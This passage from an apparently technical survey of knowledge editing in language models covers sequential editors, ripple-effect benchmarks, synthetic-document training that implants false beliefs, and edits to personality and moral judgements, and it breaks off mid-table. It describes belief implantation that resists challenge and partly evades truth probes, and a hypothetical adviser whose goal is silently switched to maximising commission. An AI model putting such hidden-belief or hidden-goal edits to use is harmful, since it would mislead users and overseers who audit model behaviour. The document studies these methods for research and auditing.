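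A bigger problem is the assumption that corrections have a fixed maximum length, because the feedback between values and weights makes corrections longer as the weights grow. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* acknowledges this, and its experiments include an example. When MEMIT is used with a history term, the norm of the weights should grow at most logarithmically, but it rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, and the model's performance dropped sharply at the same time. The limits on growth therefore can't rule out a collapse, though they help explain why editors with a history term last longer.

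The same paper tested the editors on four models with 10,000 edits, made one at a time. AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT did much better. On Qwen3-8B, its efficacy was 98.8% after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 91.3% after 10,000, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. But success on rewordings was 49.0% by the end, and the score for preserving the model's answers to other prompts was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. Taken at face value, these results mean an editor can prevent collapse and still have many side effects.

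An editor network can also learn to preserve earlier edits. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds on RLEdit, which trains such a network by reinforcement learning on whole sequences of edits. The network gets a lower reward if the new edit fails, if recent edits stop working, or if answers to unrelated prompts change. HiEdit adds a second network that chooses which half of the available layers to change for each edit.

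After 8,000 single zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, efficacy was 82.1% for HiEdit, 81.4% for RLEdit and 16.2% for AlphaEdit. Choosing the right layers to edit mainly helped preserve answers to unrelated prompts. With randomly chosen layers, efficacy was still 80.1%, but the score on unrelated prompts fell from 48.4% to 33.6%. In a longer run, Wang and colleagues found that scores on most general tasks were close to the unedited model's after 10,000 edits and remained high after 20,000.

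### Editing a separate memory

All of these methods change matrices that the model uses for every text. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) leaves those matrices unchanged and instead edits a conditional memory, a table of learned vectors for short sequences of tokens, known as n-grams, which the model looks up as it reads. At the end of "the Space Needle", for example, it might retrieve one vector for "Space Needle" and another for "the Space Needle", and use both in its ordinary computation. The memory is part of the model, so the method only works on models that already have one, such as LongCat-Flash-Lite, which Cai and colleagues used.

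EngramEdit first has the model reword the fact in several ways. It then searches for a single shift, δ, that makes the model give the new answer for every wording when added to what the memory supplies at the subject's last token. Finally, it chooses changes to the vectors of the n-grams involved that add up to δ. The penalty on each change u, λ‖u‖², is larger for short or common n-grams because unrelated texts are more likely to contain them.

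Suppose that δ has length 1 and the penalties are 0.3 for "Space Needle" and 0.1 for "the Space Needle". The best changes then have lengths of about 0.23 and 0.70, so the longer phrase gets three quarters of the edit. EngramEdit solves this problem for a batch of facts together. If two facts share an n-gram, it makes one change to that n-gram's vector that takes both facts into account.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits with EngramEdit, efficacy was 99.5%, paraphrase success was 97.0%, and neighbourhood success was 85.2%, down from 86.8% before editing. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its original average score on six general tasks. Much of this protection seems to come from where the edits are stored. When Cai and colleagues just fine-tuned the memory vectors at the subject's last token, neighbourhood success was also 85.2% and the model largely kept its general abilities. But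 paraphrase success was only 59.1%, so EngramEdit's more elaborate procedure mainly helps with rewordings.

### When the model has to write the whole answer

Standard tests often give the model more help than it would have in use. Suppose the correct answer is "12 May 1977". A test may check whether the model predicts "12", then supply "12" whatever the model predicted and check for "May", and so on. Researchers call this teacher forcing. If the answer has four tokens and the model gets only the first wrong, a test that counts correct tokens scores it 75%. In ordinary use, the model would continue from its own mistake and might never produce the right date. Teacher forcing also fixes where the answer ends, so it misses cases where the model gives the new answer and then goes back to the old one.

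Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, instead let edited models write freely and stop by themselves, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. This type of evaluation came from earlier work, including *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025). After 1,000 single zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer in only 18.7% of cases, and the model edited with MEMIT in 0.1%. GRACE, which keeps edits in an external store, barely affected unrelated answers, but the model gave the new answer in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 2.8% before editing.

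These are four sets of results for AlphaEdit on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3:

| Source | Edits | Facts per update | CounterFact (%) | zsRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,000 | 100 | 98.9 | 94.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | 4,000 | 1 | 90.2 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 8,000 | 1 | 73.1 | 16.2 |
| Li and colleagues, free answers | 1,000 | 1 | 61.0 | 18.7 |

Free generation can't be the only reason for the low scores, because Wang and colleagues measured 16.2% on zsRE with a token-by-token score. Their run had more edits and wrote one fact per update instead of 100, and either difference could have lowered AlphaEdit's score. The scoring rule also changed which method scored higher. Under the usual rule, AlphaEdit scored 73.1% on CounterFact and HiEdit scored 66.5%. When Wang and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction,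 AlphaEdit fell to 11.6% and HiEdit to 31.7%.

Li and colleagues think a model may store an edited fact without using it when it writes freely, and they designed EtCon to correct this. EtCon first fine-tunes a few MLP layers on the new answer, preceded by reasoning the model wrote. To limit the change, it stops training on a token once that token's probability has risen by a set ratio. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes several complete answers to each question, and training favours those that reach the new fact without contradicting themselves. With EtCon, 73.5% of the freely written answers were right after 1,000 zsRE edits, and 58.2% after 3,000.

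Most of the gain comes from the reinforcement learning. On CounterFact, the first stage alone scored 3.3%, and both stages together scored 67.1%. Adding reinforcement learning to AlphaEdit raised its zsRE score from 18.7% to 50.4%, while the same training raised the unedited model's score only from 2.8% to 5.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit had stored many facts that the model wasn't using.

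Another possible explanation is that even a weak edit makes the new answer just common enough for training to reinforce it. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes gives, and an unedited model hardly ever gives the new one. Reinforcement learning also couldn't repair a model that had already collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B, edited with AlphaEdit on a third dataset, QAEdit, scored zero both before and after reinforcement learning.

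### Ordinary fine-tuning on all the facts

Fine-tuning has usually looked like a poor way to edit facts. In the long-run comparison by Liu and colleagues, it reached only 8.6% efficacy on zsRE with Llama-3. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor performance to how researchers had trained the model, which was on one fact at a time until it had fully learned it, without returning to earlier facts. Fine-tuning worked much better when Yang and colleagues used the normal procedure, which passes through the whole set of facts several times in small batches.

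The example of the two towers shows why repeated passes help. After one edit to move the Space Needle to Paris and another to correct the second tower, the Space Needle's output was (0.6, 0.16), which means Seattle. Repeating both edits brings it to about (0.22, 0.70), which means Paris, and the second tower's output is still correct. Each further round brings the Space Needle's output closer to (0, 1).

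Their full method, LocFT-BF, trains MLP weights in the middle to late layers. In slides of the same title, Yang (2026) describes tests on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 3,000 facts from each of three datasets. LocFT-BF had the highest efficacy in every setting, ahead of AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, and led the runner-up by 33.7%. Yang and colleagues also report that it can make 100,000 edits, and can edit models with 72 billion parameters, without reducing general abilities.

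LocFT-BF largely avoids having to withstand a long sequence of edits, because it goes through all the facts several times during training. The developer must therefore have all of them available at that point. If another correction arrives a month later, the developer would have to train on the old facts again or risk overwriting some of them. The batch-equivalent method has an advantage here, since it needs only running totals and a copy of the original model.

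### Do these edits also survive fine-tuning?

An edit could last through 10,000 further edits and still disappear in one round of fine-tuning. Norm anchors and history terms limit how the editing method changes the weights, but not how later training changes them. For example, AlphaEdit protects earlier edits from later ones, yet Cheng and colleagues found that its edits generally decayed more than MEMIT's under fine-tuning.

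The main experiments on MOSE, HiEdit, EngramEdit, EtCon and the batch-equivalent method did not include fine-tuning on an unrelated task after editing. EtCon trains the model further, but on the edited facts, which should strengthen the edits.

Edits made with EngramEdit may survive fine-tuning better than other edits, because a memory vector receives a gradient only when the model looks it up. Training text that never mentions the Space Needle would leave the vector for "the Space Needle" largely unchanged. But fine-tuning could still change how the rest of the network uses that vector. In Wen and Zhang's experiments, training only the later layers removed some edits even though the edited layer was frozen. Fine-tuning LongCat-Flash-Lite with its memory frozen would show whether edits stored there can be removed the same way.

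## Whether an edited fact carries over to related facts

An edit can last and still leave the model's knowledge inconsistent. Suppose that a model knows a chemist called Maria, who lives in Lisbon, and an edit moves her to Toronto. Paraphrase success only shows that the model gives the new city when someone rewords the question. But the move also has consequences for other questions:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
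|---|---|---|
| Which country does Maria live in? | Portugal | Canada |
| Which currency do the shops near her home take? | Euro | Canadian dollar |
| What is her birthplace? | Porto | Porto |
| What is the capital of Portugal? | Lisbon | Lisbon |
| Where does her husband live? | Lisbon | Open |
| Which university employs her? | Lisbon | Open |

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) treats a model's knowledge as a set of subject-relation-object triples. It defines an edit's ripple effect as the set of other triples that the model has to add, change or delete to fit the new fact, and the edit's severity as the size of that set. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit, because it would also change the country of the Colosseum and many other facts.

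Ripple effects are hard to score because an edit can leave related facts open. A one-sentence edit gives no reason for Maria's move, so it doesn't settle whether she changed jobs or whether her husband came too. Test designers must leave such questions out or decide on an answer. One study discussed below changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian and counts Arabic as the correct answer for his main language, which doesn't follow from his citizenship.

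### Six tests of a ripple effect

Cohen and his co-authors built RippleEdits, a benchmark of several thousand edits, by generating questions from the database Wikidata with hand-written rules for 54 kinds of relation. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Test | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
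| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling of Prince is not Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Same as before |

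The paper isn't entirely consistent about what should change after an edit. Its example keeps Prince's mother fixed, but one of its rules for generating questions assigns a person the same mother as their sibling, which would give Prince a new mother.

Both compositionality tests take two steps. In the first, the model has to identify Prince's new sibling and then recall a fact about that sibling. In the second, it has to work out that the founder is Prince before it can use the edit. MQuAKE, another benchmark from 2023, focuses on multi-hop questions like these, which require the model to combine an edited fact with others. "Who is the mayor of the city where Maria lives?" takes two steps, and asking for the mayor's party adds a third.

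Cohen and colleagues tested whether edits made with ROME, MEMIT and MEND carry over to related facts. They counted only edits that had worked on the prompt used to make them, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%. A baseline that left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", did better. For randomly chosen facts and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it scored 82.5%, against 48.7% for ROME.

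This fits how a transformer works. When the fact is in the prompt, attention can carry it to any later token, and the model can combine it with other facts it has learned. A ROME edit instead affects the computation through one layer's response to the subject's name.

Accuracy varied widely across the tests being averaged. On aliases it was at least 86.8% in every setting, but on logical generalisation, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because so many other facts depend on them.

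When the model failed on a related fact, the edit had usually disturbed that fact without correcting it. In a sample of 200 such failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave its original answer in 20.5% of cases, something like "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%.

### What the newer scores measure

AlphaEdit writes facts far more reliably than ROME, but its edits don't carry over to related facts much better. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) ran RippleEdits on 100 single edits to popular subjects. The paper's own editor, also called SUIT, restricts the key and the value to the directions that matter most for the edit.

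| Test | MEMIT (%) | AlphaEdit (%) | SUIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Compositionality I | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Compositionality II | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Preservation | 7.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Relation specificity | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

The gap between the two kinds of two-step question probably comes from how these edits work. "What is the profession of Prince's sibling?" contains Prince's name, so the edited layers receive the key that triggers the new value. "Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records?" doesn't name him, and although the model may work out that the founder is Prince, the edit has no effect if this happens after the edited layers or in a form that doesn't resemble the key.

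That doesn't fully explain why all three editors scored exactly zero. In the original RippleEdits experiments on GPT-2, MEMIT averaged 39.1% on this test across all three groups of edits. Some of the difference may come from the choice of subjects, the model or the scoring.

A more recent paper, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports much higher figures for facts that should change. It divides the facts related to an edit into those that should change and those that should stay the same. Across five editors on GPT-J, the edited model gave the new answer for an average of 62.5% of the facts that should change, and lost the right answer to an average of 64.7% of the facts that should stay the same.

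The rise from 21% to about 63% isn't good evidence of progress. The second figure averages results across different kinds of implied fact and five editors. More importantly, AlphaEdit itself scored 60.4% on logical generalisation for GPT-J in Huang and his co-authors' main experiments, which also used popular subjects. In those experiments, every editor received the neighbouring facts along with the main one and wrote them directly into the model. If Maria's new country is one of the requested edits, a correct answer about it doesn't show that the edit to her city has spread. The averages may come from the same procedure, so Park and colleagues' lower score is a better guide to how far a single edit spreads on its own.

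The two papers are easier to reconcile on facts that should stay the same. AlphaEdit scored 59.7% on relation specificity in Park and colleagues' test, so even single edits disturbed about 40% of the other facts about their subjects. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues made 839 edits in sequence, ten at a time, so damage could accumulate. The perfect preservation score is less impressive than it looks, because it only covers relations that can have several answers, such as siblings, and in the original scoring the model passes if it names any one of the old answers.

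AlphaEdit disturbed 71.2% of the facts that should have stayed fixed, the most of the five editors, although it is designed to protect old knowledge. One likely reason is that the key represents Maria as a whole, so the new value replaces what the layer returned for her birthplace as well as for her city. AlphaEdit protects a sample of Wikipedia facts, but this doesn't guarantee that the edit will leave her birthplace unchanged.

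Huang and colleagues propose choosing the values for an edit and its neighbours together. Their method discourages both large changes to facts whose keys resemble those of protected facts and very different values for facts with similar keys. It also rejects an edit if the chosen values don't produce the intended answers. On LLaMA3, the method scored 72.1% on logical generalisation, compared with 63.1% for the next best editor, and it also did better on protected facts. But it first has to list which facts should change, using logical rules and a language model, rather than leaving the edited model to infer them.

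### Spread through shared parameters

Logic may have little to do with where an edit spreads. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose that it spreads to facts that depend on similar parameters. For a fact x, let P(x) be the probability that the model gives its answer, and let the gradient ∇P(x) record how much a small increase in each weight would change that probability. If training makes x more likely by adding η∇P(x) to the weights, where η is a small number, the probability of another fact y changes by approximately

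η⟨∇P(x), ∇P(y)⟩

Here ⟨·,·⟩ again means the sum of the products of matching entries. Qin and colleagues' measure, GradSim, divides this sum by the lengths of the two gradients:

GradSim(x, y) = ⟨∇P(x), ∇P(y)⟩ / (‖∇P(x)‖ ‖∇P(y)‖)

Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient for x is (3, 4). A fact with gradient (4, 3) has a GradSim of 24/25 = 0.96, so training on x makes that fact more likely too. If the fact's gradient is (4, −3) instead, its GradSim is 0 and its probability hardly changes. The calculation doesn't depend on what the facts mean. GradSim is only a rough guide to the effects of ROME and MEMIT, which don't change the weights by following this gradient.

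Qin and colleagues used both methods to edit GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. They found a correlation as high as 0.85 between GradSim and how well the edited models answered questions about implied facts. They then used the edit that makes DiCaprio a Syrian citizen to look at three kinds of failure.

After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models still completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation have very similar gradients, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language he speaks. For that question, GradSim, a measure of gradient similarity, was much higher for "Syria" than for "Arabic". When Qin and colleagues edited a fact in English or Chinese and asked about it in the other language, the bilingual model Baichuan often failed to give the new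 answer. GradSim between the two languages was close to zero.

The paper's abstract links these failures to low similarity, which fits only the cross-language case well. With negation, similarity is very high and the edit spreads where it shouldn't. A better summary is that similarity affects how far an edit spreads, and errors occur when that spread doesn't match what logic requires.

The evidence for this account is only correlational, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. They also found no significant correlation between GradSim and changes in facts that should stay the same, which they take as confirmation that GradSim is specific to ripple effects. But if edits spread through shared parameters whether or not the facts are logically related, GradSim should predict unwanted changes as well as wanted ones. Perhaps some facts that should have stayed the same became more likely and others less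 likely, which would hide the relationship. Testing whether GradSim predicts the size of these changes, ignoring their direction, would help settle this.

### Training an editor to spread its edits

MEND trains its editor network to make an edit work on rewordings of the fact, but that training doesn't reward getting the fact's consequences right. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) trains the network on those consequences. During training, the network modifies the gradient for a new fact, such as Keir Starmer becoming prime minister of the UK. The edited model is then scored on questions that depend on the fact, such as the prime minister's year of birth. Over many examples, the network should learn to produce updates that let the model answer such questions.

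Liu and colleagues also noticed a weakness in RippleEdits. In their test set, the answer to 31.9% of the questions appeared word for word in the edited fact, so a model could get these right by repeating what it had just learned. A model that answers "Syria" to every question about DiCaprio would do well on them. They therefore scored the two kinds of question separately, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model:

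| Method | Answer appears in the edit (%) | Answer does not appear (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |
| Training all weights on the fact | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |

Training on the fact greatly improved the model's score on the fact itself but slightly lowered its score on the consequences, so the model had learned the sentence without learning what follows from it. PropMEND did as well on the harder questions as putting the fact in the prompt. Unlike most of the other methods, it also improved accuracy on questions whose answers should not change.

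Still, 22.4% is low, partly because many RippleEdits questions are about obscure people and places. A model that doesn't know who Starmer's siblings are can't name the prime minister's siblings, however well the edit spreads. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues built a second dataset of invented people with links to well-known places. One fictional man, Adam Jacobson, comes from the United States, lived in South Korea and died in China. The model has to answer questions such as which currency his country of birth uses.

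On this dataset, models edited with PropMEND answered 64.0% of the questions correctly when the entities and relations were familiar from the editor's training. Accuracy fell to 17.7% in the hardest unfamiliar setting, where PropMEND's lead over the other methods was much smaller. The editor seems to have learned mostly how to spread facts along particular kinds of relation, rather than how to work out what any new fact implies. A developer would need to train it on the relations that matter, and could still miss consequences that nobody thought of.

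### Teaching the background as well as the fact

During pretraining, a model learns a fact from many documents that connect it with other things. It learns the usual baking temperature, for example, from recipes, textbooks and arguments about ovens. Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this. Developers write a background story in which the new fact is true, use a language model to generate thousands of documents consistent with that story, and train the target model on them.

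Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared training on generated documents with AlphaEdit and with prompting as ways to teach a model false facts. One of these facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Each fact had a background story with supporting details and consequences, which also helps answer questions that a bare edit leaves open. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture with LoRA. For prompting, they used the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts. They gave AlphaEdit the story as a list of single-sentence facts.

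The 24 facts ranged from plausible claims about recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues assessed how deeply the model held each fact by asking three things:

- Does the model use the fact in related tasks? They asked for code for a smart oven, for advice on safety in commercial bakeries, and for rough estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget, without stating the baking temperature.
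- Does the fact survive a challenge? They told the model that its training had included something false and asked what it really believed. They also asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
- Does the model represent the fact internally as it represents true statements? They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones.

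AlphaEdit did poorly throughout: it often succeeded with one aspect of a fact but did not produce a coherent set of answers. Prompting did well on related tasks, as it had in RippleEdits, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents generally used the facts in related tasks and defended them, except for some of the most implausible ones. Asking a trained Qwen model to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

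The probe results were more mixed. A standard probe mostly classified the new facts as true after either prompting or document training. For a stricter test, the researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into an 8-billion-parameter model and trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, including the implanted ones. These probes detected most of the false facts, but after document training they missed all the false facts about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

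Implausible facts were harder to implant. The probability the model assigned to each false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation in most of the later scores. An implanted fact can also affect a model's answers in one setting but not in another. In the gravity example, the trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

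The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is designed for facts that link one subject to one object. A sentence about the narrow result of a vote on abortion in Kansas doesn't fit that form well, and long phrases around the subject make the subject's key less precise. Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit more rewordings of each fact, but this didn't consistently improve the results. The synthetic documents also state some of the consequences outright, so some of what looks like inference may be recall of the training text.

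The variety of the documents matters as well as their number. When the researchers used 40,000 rewordings of the background story instead of 40,000 varied documents, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions that required it to connect the fact with other knowledge. Varied documents seem to make the model link the fact to more of what it knows.

Implanting a fact deeply doesn't seem to require a high-rank change to the weights. A rank-one LoRA, which has the same rank as a ROME edit, did much worse than a rank-64 LoRA after one pass through the documents, but it implanted the facts strongly after ten. The comparison isn't exact, because LoRA usually changes many matrices and ROME changes only one. Still, it suggests that ROME's edits are shallow because of what ROME optimises and where it changes the weights, not just because its update has rank one.

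Training on synthetic documents also made the models mention the new fact too often, even in answers to only distantly related questions. Mixing web pages into the training data and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix reduced this but didn't eliminate it.

### Changing an answer and changing a belief

These experiments show that changing a model's answer is different from changing its belief. "Belief" here refers to how the model behaves and how it represents a fact, and implies nothing about conscious experience. Slocum and colleagues count a fact as more deeply believed the more it behaves like facts the model learned in pretraining. If a model answers that cakes bake at 450°F but sets a smart oven to 350°F, only its answer has changed. If it sets the oven to 450°F but gives up the figure as soon as someone questions it, more than its answer has changed, but the new belief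 is still shallower than an ordinary one.

Efficacy and paraphrase success only measure whether the model gives the new answer, so even a perfect score on both is weak evidence that its belief changed. RippleEdits tests whether the model uses the new fact when answering related questions. A high score there is stronger evidence, provided that the model can't get it by repeating the edited sentence. But prompting a model with the new fact also does well on RippleEdits, and it fails when the model is challenged, so using a fact isn't enough to show a change in belief either.

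A deeper belief might also last longer. Wen and Zhang suggested that varied phrasing helps pretrained facts survive fine-tuning. If so, facts learned from synthetic documents should outlast facts edited in with ROME. However, the challenges in *Believe It or Not* described here took place in conversation, and a model that defends a fact about cakes when challenged could still lose it after fine-tuning on film reviews. Fine-tuning models on the same unrelated text after ROME edits and after document training would show whether deeper beliefs last longer.

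## Facts, dispositions and goals as things to edit

A model that sets a smart oven to 450°F for a cake is acting on a false belief, but it may be as polite as before and still be trying to bake the cake well. Changing how a model tends to act, or what it is trying to achieve, is a different task from changing what it takes to be true, and it isn't obvious that methods for editing facts can do it.

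### Three definitions and some hard cases

Editing methods treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. A disposition, such as brevity or agreeableness, is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. A goal is an outcome that a system chooses its actions to bring about, and the system changes those actions when circumstances change. None of these definitions implies that the system feels or wants anything.

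Suppose a model completes "I am an" with "extravert". This is a fact whose subject is the model. The matching disposition would be a tendency to write outgoing replies. A model could call itself an extravert but write reserved replies, or call itself shy but write outgoing ones. The two may still be connected, because people who describe themselves as extraverts probably write differently from people who don't, and the model learned from their writing. An edit to the self-description might therefore shift the disposition, but only a test of the model's other replies can show whether it did.

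A model that always answers in about 40 words has a disposition, and it may also have the goal of saving the user time. Suppose its short answer leaves the user with three more questions, so that the user reads 160 words when a single 100-word answer would have covered everything. A model with the goal would give the 100-word answer, while a model with only the disposition would still give the 40-word one.

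A chess program that searches for the moves most likely to win has a goal by this definition. If the opponent blocks one attack, the program prepares another. The goal is narrow, since the program can only choose among legal moves and will never try to distract its opponent. In a traditional program, the goal is also easy to edit. Reversing the sign of the score the program gives each position makes the same search look for ways to lose.

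A neural network trained to copy grandmasters' moves is harder to classify. It may have learned to try to win, or it may have learned thousands of habits, such as castling early, that usually lead to a win. Testing it in positions where those habits lose would help to show which it learned. The difference between a goal and a set of dispositions is one of degree, and the case that a system has a goal gets stronger as it adapts its actions to a wider range of circumstances.

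### The same behaviour from different goals

Suppose three programs advise a shop's customers on kettles. Program A recommends the kettle that will last longest, program B recommends the one that earns the shop the most commission, and program C always recommends steel. At present, the steel kettle lasts ten years and earns the shop £6, while the plastic one lasts four years and earns £3.

| Situation | A (longest life) | B (most commission) | C (always steel) |
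|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Steel | Steel | Steel |
| Commission on plastic rises to £8 | Steel | Plastic | Steel |
| A new steel model lasts only two years | Plastic | Steel | Steel |

The programs behave identically today, although A and B have different goals and C has only a disposition. A question about today's kettles can't tell them apart, however many times it is reworded. The test has to change the circumstances. Each new situation offers only two kettles, so it can divide the programs into at most two groups, and identifying all three takes at least two situations.

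The example also shows why efficacy is a poor measure of a goal edit, since a program's answer can change without its goal changing, and vice versa. Suppose someone edits a fact in program A so that it takes the steel kettle's life to be two years. It now recommends plastic, but its goal is the same. Now suppose someone instead gives program A the goal of program B. Its answer today is still "steel", and nobody will notice a difference until the commissions change.

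### What a fact edit needs

ROME and its successors need a subject whose name supplies the key vector, a single target answer, and a clear test of success. Dispositions and goals don't readily provide any of these.

Brevity has no subject, because it applies equally to questions about kettles and chess, which have no name in common. An editor could instead use a key that occurs in every conversation, such as the marker that opens the model's turn. The correction would then apply everywhere, which suits a disposition, but it would also apply when a user asks for a long essay. Embedded steering doesn't need a subject because it doesn't rely on a key. Program B's goal also has no subject. It covers every product in the shop, including those added after the edit, so no list of subjects would be complete.

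A single target answer is just as hard to find. ROME edits a model to give one particular answer, but short answers about kettles and chess share few words. For program B, the right word is "steel" today and "plastic" once the commission changes. An edit targeting either word would produce something more like program C.

Success is also harder to define. Measuring brevity requires averaging over many varied prompts, and measuring agreeableness also requires a judge. A fixed set of prompts can miss changes that nobody thought to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem with an automated audit in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. One language model reads pairs of answers from the original and the changed model and describes how they differ. Another then uses that description to judge which of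 the two models wrote other answers, which were not used to write the description.

When Pope and colleagues audited a model after knowledge editing, they found statistically reliable differences in an average of 41 out of 135 categories of behaviour. The differences were small. The score for telling the edited model from the original averaged 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, a factual edit can apparently shift a model's dispositions unintentionally. Even a broad audit might not detect an edit to a goal, as with program A after its change of goal, unless the prompts include situations in which the old and new goals favour different actions.

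### Editing a model's answers about itself

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, use "I" or "me" as the missing subject. Their method, PALETTE, starts from a questionnaire based on the Myers-Briggs types, which sort people by four pairs of traits, such as thinking and feeling. One question asks whether emotional appeals or factual arguments are more persuasive. If the model's answer starts with "I usually feel more persuaded by" and continues with "emotionally", PALETTE uses r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, to make it continue with "factual". PALETTE makes twelve such edits for each trait by default.

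The researchers then tested the edited models on opening remarks from a collection of emotional conversations. GPT-4o judged how far each reply expressed the intended trait and how far it expressed the opposite, as percentages adding up to 100. Since the remarks weren't personality questions, this measures a disposition in new situations. These are some of the average scores for the intended trait:

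| Model and trait | Unedited (%) | MEMIT (%) | r-ROME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, thinking | 36.5 | 45.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extraversion | 41.0 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| Mistral-7B, thinking | 38.1 | 39.9 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B, extraversion | 47.6 | 47.5 | 48.5 |

Averaged over all eight traits, r-ROME raised the score by 11.5 percentage points on Qwen and 5.4 on Mistral, while MEMIT raised it by about 2 on each. Training with a form of LoRA on at least 10,000 examples per trait raised it by about 15 points on Qwen, so r-ROME's twelve edits did surprisingly well on that smaller model. On Mistral, for every trait, asking for the trait in the prompt worked better than editing.

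Hwang and colleagues suggest that MEMIT generalises too rigidly for something as varied as personality, but didn't test this. MEMIT's edits may also be weaker simply because MEMIT, unlike ROME, doesn't enforce the new value exactly.

Using the same subject for every edit creates another problem. If "I" produced exactly the same key each time, each edit would replace the value written by the previous one, and only the last of the twelve would survive. The keys differ somewhat, because a different question comes before "I" in each prompt, but they probably overlap a good deal. Consistent with this, Qwen's extraversion score was 51.4% after four edits, 52.4% after twelve and 47.5% after sixteen, so most of the gain came from the first four edits.

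It is also unclear whether PALETTE changes how the model represents itself, as Hwang and colleagues claim, because users write "I" too. In the paper's example conversation, the user's remark begins "I had a good day at work", and the reply from the model edited for thinking doesn't contain "I". The edit may therefore have worked through the user's "I" instead of the model's. Repeating the test with remarks that contain no first-person pronouns would help to settle this.

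PALETTE's test of robustness is hard to interpret as well. Hwang and colleagues prompted each model to show the opposite trait, and calculated

R = 1 / |p − 0.5|

where p is the trait score under that prompt. R is highest when the model shows both traits equally. If an edit for thinking held so firmly that the model scored 90% for thinking under a prompt for feeling, R would be only 2.5. A model that drifted to 55% would get 20. The formula rewards neutrality, when a lasting disposition should stay close to the intended trait.

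The edits did little damage to the quality of Qwen's replies, except that editing for the "perceiving" trait lowered naturalness from 4.08 to 3.64 out of 5. Hwang and colleagues report the same weakness in Mistral, but the Mistral table has exactly the same numbers as the Qwen table, so it probably repeats Qwen's results by mistake. They did not fine-tune the edited models on anything else, so their results don't show how long the new traits would last.

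### Editing moral judgements

Moral judgements fit the format of a fact edit more easily. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) write each one as an action, a verb and a judgement. One edit changes what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". GPT-4 generated more than 1,200 of these edits, divided among four ethical theories. For each edit, it also wrote ten rewordings of the action and ten of the verb.

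The main experiments used GPT2-XL. They compared ROME with LoRA, with fine-tuning of a single layer, and with two methods that leave the original weights alone: SERAC, which passes relevant questions to a separate model, and IKE, which puts examples of the edit in the prompt. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Method | Original sentence | Reworded verb | Reworded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
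| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
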